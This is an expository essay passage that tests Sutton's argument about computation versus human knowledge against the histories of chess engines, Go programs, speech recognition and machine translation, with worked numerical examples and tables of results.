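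Later recipes also use the results of games. Next Chess Move's *Update NNUE architecture to SFNNv7 with larger L1 size of 2048* records one with five stages, the first of which drew its positions from a 178-gigabyte file. In some later stages the target is a mixture:

target = λ × search evaluation + (1 − λ) × game result

If the search gives White an expected score of 0.6, White wins (a result of 1), and λ is 0.75, the network's training target is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.70. Much of the training data now comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's approach. According to Stockfish's notes on version 19, a strong Leela network has rescored all the hundreds of billions of training positions. Stockfish's small, fast network is therefore trained on scores from a large network that learned through self-play.

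Stockfish's developers kept the hand-written evaluation for three years after the network arrived. By August 2023 it was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to Stockfish documentation quoted in Lichess' *SF wiki exploration*. This gap overstates how firmly hand-written knowledge had levelled off, because the developers had stopped improving it in 2020. The engine still used the hand-written evaluation in nearly decided positions, where speed mattered more than accuracy. The developers had also hoped to get ideas from it for new network inputs or search improvements, but this did not happen. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reports that the code made up roughly a quarter of the program. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it weakened the engine by between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo, or about 0.3 points per 100 games. The developers accepted this loss to reduce the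 program's complexity, which is also one of Sutton's objections to built-in knowledge.

### Human-chosen inputs return

In November 2025 the developers added *threat features* to the network's input. Each one switches on when a particular piece attacks the square of another, as when a white knight on f3 attacks a black pawn on e5. Giraffe, a 2015 engine mentioned by Silver and colleagues, had already used a similar idea. Its network received maps of the lowest-valued attacker and defender of each square.

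Threat features encode which pieces attack which, information already implied by the positions of the pieces. But NNUE's first layer adds up contributions from single pieces, so the later layers must compute how the pieces interact, and those layers have to stay small to be fast. A feature for each pair of attacking and attacked pieces leaves them less to compute. The developers choose which relations the network receives as inputs and training sets the value of each, whereas Deep Blue's team had to decide both.

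The release notes do not show how much this helped, because their figures also include changes to the search and the training. They report a gain of up to 46 Elo over version 17 for Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, and up to 44 more for version 19. The developers' tests of individual changes are better evidence. In each test, the old and new versions play each other until the results are about 19 times more likely under one of two hypotheses than under the other, for example that the change adds 2 Elo or that it adds nothing. The table gives gains and 95% margins calculated from game counts in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026) and *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832* (2026).

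| Change, each with a newly trained network | Thinking time | Games | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat features added, November 2025 | Short | 63,424 | 2.0 ± 1.4 |
| | Long | 27,876 | 3.8 ± 2.0 |
| | Very long | 12,458 | 7.0 ± 2.7 |
| Threats against kings removed, February 2026 | Short | 33,664 | 2.4 ± 1.9 |
| | Long | 46,896 | 1.5 ± 1.5 |
| Features for pawns blocked by pawns added, April 2026 | Short | 47,520 | 2.5 ± 1.6 |
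| | Long | 123,756 | 1.4 ± 0.9 |

These gains are probably a little too high, because a test that stops as soon as a change looks good tends to stop during a lucky run. Threat features still clearly helped, but they account for only a small part of the 46 points. They helped more on ARM processors, the type in most phones, where the developers measured a gain of 13.9 Elo.

The gain from threat features grew with thinking time, which is the opposite of what follows from Sutton's argument. One contributor to *Stockfish TI is coming* (2025), a discussion on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, had expected the advantage to shrink towards zero as the engine searched more positions. Another replied that the new features slow the engine down, so it needs enough time for the better evaluation to make up for the lost speed. If so, the trend may partly reflect a slowdown that matters less in long games,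 and the features themselves need not become more valuable with compute. The gain from blocked-pawn features did not grow with thinking time.

The developers have also removed features that turned out to be unnecessary. Dropping threats against kings made the network file 13 megabytes smaller with no sign of weaker play. In the notes on version 19, the developers also report removing redundant threat features, and they credit new "pawn-pair features" with making the engine stronger. These may have developed from the blocked-pawn features of April, but they are part of a later version of the network, so the April tests do not measure their effect.

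Lombardo (2024), in *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks*, writes that these networks displaced hand-written evaluations without needing human knowledge. That is true of the values, which training now sets, but less true of the inputs. Even the 2020 design, which describes every piece in relation to the king, reflects a player's understanding that the same knight can be harmless or dangerous depending on where the king is.

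### The search and the testing

Stockfish's search has changed less fundamentally than its evaluation. AlphaZero used Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising moves and averages the network's estimates over the positions they lead to. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero's search gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish's alpha-beta search did. They suggested that averaging cancels out a network's mistakes, while alpha-beta search can carry the largest mistake back to the choice of move. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, although their work gave good reason to expect it to disappear from engines with learned evaluations. According to the notes on version 19, Stockfish consistently wins the engine championships.

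That search contains many shortcuts that people designed. In one, the program checks what would happen if it passed its turn. If its position would still be very good, the program stops examining that line, because a real move is almost always better than a pass. The exception is *zugzwang*, where every move worsens the player's position, so programmers add a simple test for positions where it might occur.

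Stockfish's developers use the results of test games to decide which of their ideas to keep. For version 15, released in 2022, they tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, or about 1.5%, according to the release notes. Volunteers lent the computers, which played roughly a billion games in a year. People who know the engine well still propose the changes, but finding the few that work takes an enormous amount of computation.

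## Go programs

Programs that combined a hand-written evaluation with alpha-beta search beat the world chess champion, but programs that used the same methods stayed weak at Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (2012) estimates that a player has about 200 possible moves per turn, compared with 37 in chess, and that a game lasts about 300 turns.

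Evaluating positions was as much of an obstacle as the number of moves. Counting pieces gives a chess program a useful first estimate. In Go, a player often takes the lead in territory by accepting a worse strategic position, and nobody found a good formula for weighing the two. After more than three decades of work, the best hand-written evaluations judged positions at a beginner's level.

### Monte Carlo tree search

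In 2006, developers began to replace the evaluation with random games. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, keeps a tree of positions and repeats four steps. It follows the most promising moves down the tree, usually with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. When it leaves the tree, it plays a partly random game, called a *rollout*, to the end. It adds the result to the record of each move on the path, then adds one new position to the tree. A move that has led to 60 wins in 100 games has a value of 0.6, and the search plays more of its later games through moves with good records.

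Before this change, the strongest Go programs ranked 6 kyu on KGS, an online Go server. By 2012, the program Zen had reached 4 dan, in the top 5% of the server's ranked players. Zen was nine ranks above the older programs, so they would have needed about a nine-stone head start for an even game.

The new programs still used human knowledge. One of them, MoGo, chose its rollout moves from those that expert patterns recommended, and it did best when its developers combined hand-written knowledge with statistics from experts' games. They entered this knowledge as imaginary results. For example, a move that the patterns favour might start with a record of 8 wins in 10 imaginary games. If it then wins only 27 of 90 simulated games, its record becomes 35 out of 100, close to the 30% it achieved in simulation. Such a prior guides the early search and loses influence as compute grows, so it does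 not create an error floor.

Better knowledge in the rollouts could even weaken a program. A rollout player that chooses stronger but more predictable moves tends to repeat the same mistakes in every game, so averaging the results doesn't cancel them out.

### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

DeepMind's AlphaGo added deep neural networks to this search. One network learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through self-play, while another learned to predict who would win. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in March 2016.

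*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and learned entirely through self-play. Two earlier Go programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, had also learned from self-play, but they played only at a weak amateur level.

AlphaGo Zero has a single network. For any position it produces a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Training starts from random weights and repeats these steps:

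1. The program plays against itself and runs 1,600 simulations of tree search before each move. The search uses p to decide which moves to explore and v to judge the positions it reaches, so it needs no rollouts.
2. The program turns the number of times it tried each move into a search probability π. Early in the game, a move that received 1,120 of the 1,600 simulations gets a probability of 0.7, and the program picks its move at random according to these probabilities.
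3. When the game ends, the program applies the rules to find the winner. It labels each position with z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
4. The training procedure adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v closer to z, using positions from the latest 500,000 games.
5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and takes over self-play if it wins more than 55% of them.

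The search looks ahead, so its probabilities are usually better than the network's initial estimates. The network improves by learning to predict those probabilities, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

Within the search, each simulation follows the move with the highest value of

Q + k × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average forecast after the move, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves in that position, and k is a constant. Suppose k is 1 and N is 100. A move with Q = 0.10, P = 0.5 and 60 tries scores 0.18. A less likely move with Q = 0.05, P = 0.1 and 4 tries scores 0.25, so the search tries it next.

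Step 4 minimises a loss with three terms:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast. If the network gives v = 0.2 and the player wins, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term, a sum over all moves, penalises disagreement with the search. If the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the term is 1.14. It would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the network matched the search. The last term slightly penalises large weights θ to discourage the network from memorising its data. Nothing in the loss refers to territory, captures or any other idea from Go.

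The program played 4.9 million games in three days and rediscovered many standard corner sequences. Human beginners learn about *ladders* early, but the program was slow to learn them. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group that keeps escaping by one step, sometimes across the whole board.

### Human games compared with self-play

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict people's moves in games from KGS. The human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-taught one was beating it within 24 hours of training. The human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves, with 54.3% accuracy against 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days. According to the paper's main text, the human-trained network was also better at predicting the winners of professional games, but the paper's table gives it the larger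 error, 0.207 against 0.177.

The human-trained player led early and later lost, which fits Sutton's pattern. But the comparison held only the network design constant. One network learned from a fixed collection of mostly amateur human games, while the other learned from new games generated by an ever stronger player using 1,600 simulations per move. The experiment shows the limits of imitating that collection, but it does not show that human games are a bad starting point for self-play.

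AlphaGo Master comes closer to testing that. It used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the handcrafted features and rollouts of the version that beat Lee. In January 2017 it won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. The ratings below come from a tournament with five seconds per move. TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks.

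| Program | Human games and handcrafted features | Chips used in play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 176 graphics chips | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | n/a | 3,055 |

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, although AlphaGo Lee used 12 times as many TPUs and had trained for months. A larger version, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 to 11.

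The ratings suggest that giving up human knowledge accounts for a minority of the progress. AlphaGo Master still used human games and features, and it was already rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero added another 327 points, some of which may be due to differences in training time. Search mattered far more, since without it AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 2,130 points lower, slightly below AlphaGo Fan.

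Two changes in network design were also worth about 600 Elo each, enough for an expected 97 points from 100 games. The designers replaced a plain convolutional network with a residual one, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, and they merged the separate networks for choosing moves and predicting results. To measure these gains, they trained all the versions on the same self-play games. The residual network was much deeper than the plain one, which may explain part of its gain. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) credit the program's power above all to the learning algorithm, but gains this large show that human design still mattered a great deal. However, the design came from image recognition and contained no Go strategy.

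### What people still supplied

People gave AlphaGo Zero the rules, which it used to generate legal moves, simulate positions and score finished games. They also limited each game to 722 moves. The input was a 19 × 19 image of the stones in the current position and the seven before it. It included earlier positions because the rules forbid some repetitions, which a program cannot detect from the current board alone.

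The designers also built in symmetry. Rotating or reflecting a Go board does not change the game, so each position has up to eight equivalent forms, and the program used all of them in training. This symmetry follows exactly from the rules, so assuming it cannot impose a minimum error, as assuming false symmetries in handwritten digits can. Convolution adds a looser assumption, that nearby points matter most to one another.

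The designers also supplied the search algorithm and tuned its settings on an earlier training run. But they left out even the standard rule that stops a program from filling in its own safe points.

### KataGo's compute multipliers

AlphaGo Zero proved that a program could do without human knowledge of strategy, but not that such knowledge was no longer useful. David Wu, who wrote the open-source program KataGo, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that DeepMind deliberately avoided game-specific improvements to keep its research simple, which left many easy gains for others.

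KataGo also starts from random play and uses no human games. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2020) removed KataGo's additions one at a time from training runs of about two days to measure the factor by which each reduced the compute needed.

| Component | Type | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing quick and full searches | General | 1.37 |
| Forced exploration, with wasted tries removed from the training target | General | 1.25 |
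| Pooling information from the whole board | General | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | General | 1.30 |
| All general techniques, multiplied | | 3.56 |
| Predicting who will own each point, and the score | Go-specific | 1.65 |
| Go-specific features and optimizations | Go-specific | 1.55 |
| All Go-specific techniques, multiplied | | 2.56 |

The Go-specific features encode how many empty points are next to a group, which stones an opponent can capture in a ladder, and which areas are provably safe. The network could learn to infer all this from the stones, as AlphaGo Zero eventually did with ladders. The optimizations shorten the end of the game.

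The ownership targets give the network more feedback. A player may lose because of one misjudged corner, but the result of the game does not show which corner. A network that must also predict the owner of each of the 361 points gets a correction at every point it got wrong. The targets require knowledge of how Go is scored, but not of which moves are good.

KataGo addresses the same shortage of game results by mixing full and shorter searches. At first, it ran 600 simulations on a quarter of its turns and 100 on the rest, an average of 225. It could therefore play about 2.7 times as many games as with a full search on every turn. It learned only from the turns with a full search.

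The Go-specific multiplier of 2.56 equals 1.36 doublings of compute. Cheaper chips alone would provide the same gain in a little over two years at their recent rate of improvement. The saving is useful for a small team but far smaller than the growth in compute over the decades that Sutton considers.

Two-day runs are too short to show whether the saving lasts, and multiplying the factors assumes that the techniques' benefits do not overlap. Wu found that whole-board pooling, forced exploration and predicting the opponent's reply had little effect early in training but helped more later, and he expected their value to keep rising. The ownership and score targets were still helping at the end of the runs, when the program was about as strong as a professional.

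The border between general and Go-specific techniques is also uncertain. Go Magic's interview shows that whole-board pooling came from Wu's understanding of Go, in which the right move in one corner can depend on a fight in another. If pooling counted as Go knowledge, the comparison would reverse, with 4.09 for Go-specific techniques and 2.23 for general ones. Conversely, Wu thinks the ownership targets apply a general principle, that predicting the parts of a result helps a network predict the whole.

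The six multipliers multiply to about 9.1. Over its full 19-day run, KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of DeepMind's method, with about one-fiftieth of the compute. Wu suspects that the short ablation runs understate the techniques' value and that engineering differences explain some of the remaining gap.

KataGo's developers have since weakened one of the priors that AlphaGo Zero kept. In July 2026 they released versions built on transformers, which can combine information from any two points on the board within one layer. KataGo's training site describes these as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, and the project began using them for self-play in late August. By then, volunteers' computers had generated more than 100 million training games. Transformers can do much of what Wu added pooling to do, so a general design may now be achieving what first required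 insight into Go.

### Blind spots

The best human players now need a head start against KataGo. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 after receiving a two-stone handicap, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). In the deciding game, Shin had five hours to think and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Even so, Go professionals had thought that winning one game would be a good result for Shin.

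Yet strong Go networks misjudge certain kinds of position that people can recognise and handle. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2025) tested three ways of removing this weakness from KataGo. The first was to start some self-play games from hand-constructed examples of the difficult positions, which KataGo's developers had done since December 2022. The second was to train the program over repeated rounds against opponents that looked for its mistakes, and the third was to replace its convolutional network with a transformer. The training helped KataGo against the opponents it had prepared for, but newly trained opponents could still reliably beat all three versions by provoking blunders that people would not make.

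The hand-constructed positions are human knowledge supplied as examples. In Go Magic's interview, Wu says that these examples taught KataGo to judge correctly most of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". A person can often grasp the idea from a few examples, but the network needs examples of many variations and still fails on some of them.

The transformer's failure suggests that convolution was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only meets opponents with its own habits may never have to correct a mistake they share. If so, self-play removed the need for human examples but left Go programs with errors that human players would have exposed. Elo ratings from games between similar programs would not reveal these errors, since both players would share them.

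## Speech recognition and machine translation

Chess and Go programs can generate their own training data because the rules determine who won. No such rules determine whether a transcription or translation is correct, so people must supply examples of correct answers. Sutton still sees the same pattern in speech recognition as in games. In his account, statistical methods that used much more computation beat knowledge-based ones in a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

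The results only partly support this. The most accurate of the four systems compared relied on hand-written grammar and pronunciation rules, omitted some of the probabilities that defined the statistical approach, and used the least computation.

### DARPA's speech programme

*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, lists the goals a study group set for the programme in 1971. By 1976, a system should understand continuous speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, an artificial grammar and a narrow task. It should misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences and use about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. The group gave this a "moderate chance of success".

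Carnegie Mellon University built two of the four final systems, Harpy and Hearsay-II. The company Bolt Beranek and Newman built HWIM, short for "Hear What I Mean", and System Development Corporation (SDC) built the fourth. In the table, the branching factor is roughly the number of words the grammar allows at each point.

| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Branching factor | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
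|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II, simpler grammar | 22 | 1 | 33 | 9% | 85 |
| Hearsay-II, harder grammar | 22 | 1 | 46 | 26% | 85 |
| SDC | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% | 92 |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% | 500 |

Only Harpy clearly met the goals. It answered spoken queries about a collection of computer science abstracts, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Each speaker wore a close-talking microphone in a computer terminal room and first recorded about 20 sentences to tune the system. HWIM and SDC's system had three to six times as many possible next words as Harpy, so their error rates are not directly comparable.

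Hearsay-II worked on the same task as Harpy, but its 9% error rate comes from a test of 22 sentences, of which it got two wrong. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy, who led the Carnegie Mellon group, reports a 16% error rate for Hearsay-II on about 100 sentences, even though these came from the training data.

### How Hearsay-II combined its knowledge

Hearsay-II consisted of separate programs, each with one kind of knowledge, such as how syllables sound or which words may follow each other. They communicated through a shared database called a *blackboard*. Each program responded to entries it could use by adding its own guesses, rated up to 100. A scheduler selected which program ran next.

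Erman and colleagues trace how the system processed the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" One program cut the signal into segments and compared each with 98 sound templates. Others grouped the segments into syllables and looked up words containing those syllables. They typically proposed about 50 words at each syllable, but on average they missed a quarter of the words actually spoken.

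The system then chose a promising sequence of words to build on, "and Feldman" at the end. It extended this to "Feigenbaum and Feldman", and the grammar program listed eight words that could come before it. "By Feigenbaum and Feldman" scored 84, while the versions with "about", "cite" and "not" each scored 83. Hearsay-II joined the best phrase to "are any", which it had already found at the start of the recording. It tried extending a few rival openings, such as "are Reddy cited by", and then accepted the sentence.

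In one experiment, letting the scheduler choose the order of work gave a word-for-word error rate of 29%, compared with 48% when every program that could run did so in turn. It also more than halved the processing time.

### Why Harpy did better

Harpy used much of the same knowledge but combined it before recognition began. People wrote a grammar, a set of possible pronunciations for each word, and rules for how sounds change where two words meet. A program then took 13 hours to compile these into a single network of 15,000 nodes. Each path through the network represented one way to pronounce a sentence the grammar allowed.

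Harpy recognised speech by looking for the path that best matched the sounds. It used *beam search*, which follows many paths at once and drops those that score too far below the best. Harpy kept few paths when one was clearly ahead, but it slowed down when several scored about equally because it kept them all. It typically had to match only about 3% of the nodes.

Erman and colleagues, who built the losing system, suggest three reasons for Harpy's higher accuracy. It was efficient enough to keep considering doubtful paths for longer, so it was less likely to discard the right one. It had better rules for the boundaries between words. Its developers had also tested and tuned it more. The first reason concerns search and the second concerns human knowledge, and no experiment separated their effects.

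Harpy descended from an earlier Carnegie Mellon system, Dragon, which used a hidden Markov model. According to the abstract of Bruce Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), Harpy kept Dragon's idea of a network but not its transition probabilities, which give the likelihood of each step through the network. Harpy learned its sound templates, and some of its pronunciations, partly from recordings.

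Sutton's description fits Dragon better than Harpy. Baker's *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (1975) reports that Dragon recognised 49% of utterances correctly, on tasks with vocabularies of only 24 to 194 words. These scores do not support the claim by Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech research, that Dragon was clearly the best of the programme's recognisers (*The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, 2009).

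### Hidden Markov models

A *hidden Markov model* describes a process that moves through states that nobody observes directly. In speech, a state might be the middle of a vowel. The model has two sets of probabilities, one for moving from each state to the next and one for the sounds each state produces.

Suppose a vowel has a 0.6 chance of continuing and a 0.4 chance of ending at each time step. It lasts one step with probability 0.4 and three steps with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. The model multiplies these probabilities by the probability of the sounds heard at each step. It can match both short and drawn-out versions of a word, and estimate the probabilities from recordings without a rule for each speaker's habits.

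The model assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state, so the program can keep only the best path to each state at each time step. With 10 states and 100 time steps, this takes about 10 × 10 × 100 = 10,000 comparisons, whereas trying every path would mean checking up to 10^100 of them. Dragon used this method to find the best path through its whole network.

The fairest early comparison is between Dragon and Hearsay-I, the predecessor of Hearsay-II. Both sets of results cover 578 words, apparently from the same recordings. Hearsay-I got 45% of the words wrong and Dragon 17%. Reddy reports that Dragon also ran five to ten times slower, so in this case the statistical system did win by computing more. But it still relied on human knowledge, because people had written its grammars and its pronunciation dictionary. Baker replaced the special procedures for each kind of knowledge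 with one general method.

*A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014), by Huang, Baker and Reddy, groups Dragon with Harpy because both optimised all levels of knowledge together, while the Hearsay systems relied on partly independent modules. On that reading, Sutton is right that the simpler and more uniform design won, although he misidentifies the winner.

### The cost of deciding too early

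Patti Price of SRI International offers a rival explanation in the 1994 survey *Combining Linguistic with Statistical Methods in Automatic Speech Understanding*, arguing that the knowledge-based systems of the 1970s suffered because they made firm decisions too early. If seven modules work in sequence and each is right 90% of the time, the whole system is right 0.9^7 = 48% of the time, because no later module can recover a word that an earlier one has discarded. Statistical models happened to provide a way to postpone these decisions.

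If each module instead passes on its five best guesses, and the right answer is among them 99% of the time, it survives all seven stages 93% of the time. This improvement doesn't require adding any knowledge of language to the modules.

Harpy is good evidence for Price's explanation, since it postponed decisions, dropped the transition probabilities and still won. Reddy likewise singles out delayed decisions and the integrated network as Dragon's lasting contributions. Hearsay-II fits the explanation less well, because it also kept competing guesses on its blackboard, though it could not keep as many as Harpy.

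The explanation is also consistent with much of Sutton's case. Postponing a decision takes computation, since five guesses at each of seven stages give up to 78,125 combinations, and Price notes that later hardware allowed systems to consider ever more hypotheses. But the explanation also implies that much of the knowledge of phonetics and grammar in the failed 1970s systems may have been sound, and that the designers' mistake may have been to use each piece of it alone to make a final decision.

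### IBM and the noisy channel

IBM started its speech group in 1972. Jelinek recalls that the company feared customers would one day have all the computing power they needed, and someone suggested that speech recognition would use up a lot of it. Jelinek and a colleague, Lalit Bahl, had studied information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. They treated speech as a message that noise had garbled and looked for the words W that maximise

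P(sound | W) × P(W)

The *acoustic model* gives the first factor, the probability of the sound if the speaker said W, and the *language model* gives the second, the probability that someone would say W. By Bayes' theorem, their product is proportional to the probability of W given the sound. In this invented example, the recording sounds slightly more like "till Bob" than "tell Bob".

| Words | Probability of the sound given the words | Probability of the words | Product |
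|---|---|---|---|
| till Bob | 0.006 | 0.00001 | 0.00000006 |
| tell Bob | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.0000008 |

"Tell Bob" scores 13 times higher than the other candidate because people say it far more often. If these were the only two candidates, its probability would be 93%. The program chooses between candidates only after multiplying the two models' numbers.

The group first tested the method on sentences from an artificial grammar, where it knew P(W) exactly. A linguist on the team promised to "just make a little grammar" for real English but never did. The group instead counted *trigrams*, or three-word sequences, in a large body of text and used the counts to predict each word from the two before it.

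Most possible trigrams never occur in any given text, and assigning them a probability of zero would rule out good sentences that contain them. The program therefore took a weighted average of the trigram, word-pair and single-word frequencies. For example, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and frequencies of 0, 0.02 and 0.001, an unseen trigram gets a probability of 0.0061.

By 1984 the group had promised IBM's management a nearly real-time system with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and it delivered one. Speakers had to pause between words and train the system on their own voices.

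Jelinek's team was "sure" that grammar would improve on trigrams, and in 1987 it paid the University of Lancaster to mark up the grammatical structure of a large collection of sentences. The team also hoped that knowing the parts of speech of the preceding words would help to predict the next one, but it did not. Some more elaborate language models helped, but not enough to justify the added complexity once the internet had made huge amounts of text available. Ney's lecture slides, *Statistical Methods* (2009), list a "small" contribution from phonetics or linguistics among the lessons of 30 years of speech research. The same list includes "Avoid local decisions", which was Price's point.

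People still designed the structure of the models. They chose the set of phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language), wrote the dictionary that spelled each word in phonemes, and decided how many states each phoneme should have. IBM's researchers also knew that neighbouring sounds change how a phoneme is pronounced. With about 50 phonemes, giving each one a separate model for every pair of neighbours would take 125,000 models, too many to estimate, so the researchers had a program learn from the data which contexts were alike and group them together.

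### From translation rules to translation statistics

Machine translation began with hand-written rules. During the 1950s and 1960s, the US government wanted to read Soviet technical literature, and linguists at Georgetown University tried to encode their knowledge of language, according to Pigott's (1993) history of the translation system Systran. A rule-based translator looks up words in a dictionary and applies rules of grammar, such as moving the adjective before the noun to translate the French "chat noir" as "black cat".

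IBM's group began working on translation in 1987, using almost the same formula as before. To translate a French sentence F, its program looked for the English sentence E that maximised P(F | E) × P(E), as if the author had thought of an English sentence and a noisy channel had turned it into French. A reviewer for a 1988 conference rejected the first results, writing that "the crude force of computers is not science".

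The program, Candide, learned from 2.2 million pairs of sentences, mostly from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both languages. Nobody told it which words matched. Berger, Brown and colleagues (1994), in *The Candide System for Machine Translation*, describe how it worked this out by repeated estimation. Suppose the data consist of "the dog" with "le chien" and "the cat" with "le chat":

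1. The program starts by treating every possible match within a pair as equally likely.
2. "The" occurs with "le" twice and with "chien" once, so the program estimates that "the" becomes "le" with probability 0.5 and "chien" with probability 0.25. "Dog" becomes "chien" with probability 0.5.
3. On the next pass, "dog" is twice as likely as "the" to have produced "chien", so it gets two-thirds of the credit. Further passes strengthen the correct matches.

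Later stages of training added word order and the number of French words each English word produces. For example, "not" usually becomes "ne" and "pas". Training took 3,600 processor-hours, or ten days on 15 workstations.

DARPA, then called ARPA, compared Candide with Systran's commercial French–English system in 1993. Both systems translated 22 news and business articles (White and O'Connell, 1994, *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program*). Eleven native English speakers rated how natural each sentence was (fluency) and how much of an expert translation's meaning it contained (adequacy). They also answered comprehension questions about some of the articles. All scores run from 0 to 1.

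| Measure | Candide, 1992 | Candide, 1993 | Systran, 1992 | Systran, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.466 | 0.540 |
| Adequacy | 0.575 | 0.670 | 0.686 | 0.743 |
| Comprehension | – | 0.729 | – | 0.813 |

Candide's English was more fluent than Systran's but lost more of the meaning. Candide was only a few years old and had been trained mainly on parliamentary debates, which differ from news about company mergers. In a year, it narrowed the gap in adequacy from 0.111 to 0.073. Systran, the hand-built system, was also still improving, and its fluency rose slightly more than Candide's.

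Candide's designers also reintroduced some linguistics. Their program had to learn separately that "speaks" becomes "parle" and that "speak" becomes "parlent", although both express the same link between two verbs. So they added a step that converts each language into a more regular intermediate form before applying the statistics. Berger and colleagues explain that this was meant to make better use of limited data. In 2009, Jelinek called the statistical approach clearly dominant in both speech recognition and translation, with linguists' knowledge added "wherever it fits".

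### Neural networks

Statistical speech recognisers improved for decades but remained far less accurate than people. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as human listeners, even on clear recordings of people reading aloud.

Until about 2010, the leading recognisers first converted the *spectrum*, the strength of the sound at each frequency, into a small set of numbers called cepstral coefficients. They used a formula that engineers had designed partly to imitate human hearing. These features greatly improved the statistical systems of the time, although they discarded some of the information in the recording. When deep neural networks took over matching sounds to states, researchers went back to simpler descriptions of the spectrum and let the network find its own features. Huang and colleagues describe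 this reversal. It is the clearest instance of Sutton's pattern in the history of speech recognition, because features designed by people helped one learning method and then held back a more powerful one.

The rest of the system changed more slowly. The first successful deep recognisers kept the hidden Markov model and used the network only to score its states, so that developers could reuse decades of earlier work. Huang and colleagues report that this combination significantly reduced errors, including on recorded telephone conversations. They also attribute much of the progress since 1976 to data, which had grown to thousands of hours of speech and trillions of words of text.

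*End-to-end* networks later removed most of the remaining parts. A single network learns to turn sound into text, so it needs no pronunciation dictionary or phonemes. Many still start from a spectrum, and people still have to provide recordings and transcripts.

Translation went through a similar change in the mid-2010s. A neural translator reads the whole source sentence and writes the translation one piece at a time. It learns word matches, word order and fluency together from translated text, instead of using a separate model for each. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 as a network for translation. General language models built on it now also translate, often without training specific to the task.

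### Languages with little data

In 2026, speech recognition and machine translation are still less reliable for languages with little recorded speech or translated text. Few of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have anything like the Canadian parliament's two million matched sentences. Developers now usually train one network on many languages at once, so that what it learns from Spanish, for example, can help with a related language that has far fewer examples. This general method works less well for a language with no close relatives in the data.

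Linguistic knowledge has more to offer here than for English. Candide's intermediate forms let one example of a verb count for all its forms, which helps most where each form is rare. Price pointed out that a speech system could similarly describe each sound by a few properties, such as whether the tongue is high or low and towards the front or back of the mouth, and estimate a vowel that is rare or missing in its training data from other vowels that share those properties. Price added that detecting the properties reliably had proved difficult, and that little work had gone into it since the 1970s.

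## Image recognition

Image recognition, like speech recognition, moved from features that people designed to features that a network learned. The change is easier to measure here because many teams competed using the same training images and the same test.

A computer receives a photograph as a grid of brightness values. If the light changes or the camera moves, almost all the values change, although the scene is the same. For years, researchers tried to write formulas whose results would stay the same despite these changes.

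### How SIFT describes an image

SIFT, short for Scale Invariant Feature Transform, is one of these formulas. David Lowe of the University of British Columbia designed it to find the same object in different pictures. Lowe's *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (2004) sets out the procedure:

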